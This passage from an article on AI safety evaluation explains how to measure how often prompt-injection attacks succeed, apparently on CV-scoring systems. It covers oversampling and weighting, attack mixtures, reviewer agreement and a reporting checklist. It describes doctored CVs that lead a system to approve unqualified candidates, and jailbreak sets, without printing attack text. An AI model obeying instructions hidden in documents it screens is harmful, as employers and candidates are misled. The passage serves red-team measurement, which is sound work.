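Because a random sample can easily miss rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it with inverse-probability weighting. For example, suppose that 10 of 10 million conversations would end in disaster, and that a screening program flags 10,000 conversations, including 8 of the 10. The team tests every flagged conversation, each with a weight of 1, and a random 100,000 of the others, each with a weight of 99.9. Usually it will find only the 8 and estimate 8 disasters. About 2% of the time it will also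 find one of the other two, and the estimate will rise to about 108. The estimates average 10 over many repetitions, but a team that does this once will nearly always get an estimate that is slightly too low.

Researchers outside AI companies rarely have access to such traffic. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. For prompt injections, researchers can use the web surveys in a similar way if they account for the attacks that keyword searches miss.

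### Reporting several mixtures

When nobody knows the mix of attacks in deployment, a team can report results for several plausible mixes. This requires only a success rate for each attack type. The table shows such results for the three CV-scoring systems.

| Polished share of attacks | System A | System B | System C | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 9.8% | A |
| 10% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 9.2% | A |
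| 30% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 7.6% | B |
| 60% | 12.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | C |

An employer choosing between these systems doesn't need to know the exact share. System A is safest when the share is below 25%, B between 25% and about 45%, and C above that. If every believable estimate is under 20%, the employer can choose A. If the estimates run from 10% to 60%, B may be the sensible choice, because its rate hardly changes with the share.

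The team should choose its mixtures before it sees the results, and give a reason for each one. Otherwise it could easily end up reporting the range that makes its own system look best.

### Reviewers who disagree

The probability of keeping an attack depends on the reviewer as well as the attack. Suppose one reviewer keeps 90% of polished attacks and another keeps 70%. If the team assigns attacks to them at random, every polished attack has an 80% chance of being kept, and the weight of 1.25 is correct. But if the lenient reviewer handles all the attacks from one source and the strict reviewer handles all the attacks from another, the weights for polished attacks should be 1.11 for the first source and 1.43 for the second. Teams can avoid this problem by assigning attacks at random, and they can correct it afterward if they logged who reviewed each attack.

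To find out how much reviewers differ, a team can give a random sample of the pool, including attacks already rejected, to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict. The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading. Two reviewers who each keep 12.5% of attacks purely at random will agree 78% of the time, because they both reject most of what they see. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for this:

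kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement of 90% would give a kappa of about 0.54 here, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Reviewers should also not know whether an attack worked, unless success is one of the criteria. Evaluators can check whether this knowledge has affected reviewers' decisions by having them judge a sample without showing them the results. If reviewers keep successful and failed crude attacks equally often when they can't see the results, but favour the successful ones when they can, then weighting by type won't remove the bias.

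Some disagreements about whether an attack is valid have no right answer, so the team can report the success rate with and without the disputed attacks. For example, if reviewers can't agree on 10 of the 125 kept attacks, and 4 of those 10 succeeded, the success rate is 12.8% (16 of 125) with them and 10.4% (12 of 115) without them.

### Separate sets for typical and strong attacks

Evaluators should usually build two sets of attacks from the start, one a random sample of attacks as they arrive and the other the strongest attacks they can find. Correcting the strong set until it resembles everyday attacks is an indirect way to get an average over everyday attacks, and it loses most of what makes the strong set useful. Evaluators should never average the results from the two sets, because that average would depend on how many attacks they put in each.

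OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores on challenging prompts and, separately, forecasts for ordinary traffic, such as 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that error rates on the challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". It gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of which came from an attacking model that was not used to produce the training data. For attackers who adapt over a conversation, the model counts as safe only if it withstands all n attempts, and the card reports results for different values of n.

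### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column is a filled-in example for system A. All the figures are hypothetical.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | How often do the doctored CVs that employers now receive succeed? |
| The candidate pool | 1,000 doctored CVs, 900 crude and 100 polished |
| The filters | Reviewers kept 5% of crude attacks and 80% of polished ones, without seeing results |
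| Reviewer agreement | 90% on a blind sample of 200 (kappa 0.54) |
| What counts as success, and out of what | The system approves an unqualified candidate; one try per attack |
| Result on the curated set | 16 of 125 (12.8%) |
| Audit of rejects | 3 of 200, chosen at random (1.5%) |
| Corrected average | 2.9% (95% interval 1.9% to 5.4%) |
| Other mixtures | About 1.4% if 2% of attacks are polished, 6.7% if 30% are |
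| Known gaps | No instructions hidden in images; if these are 5% of real attacks, the 2.9% could be anything from 2.8% to 7.8% |
| Result on strong attacks | 16 of 80 polished attacks (20%, interval about 12% to 30%); no adaptive attacker tried |
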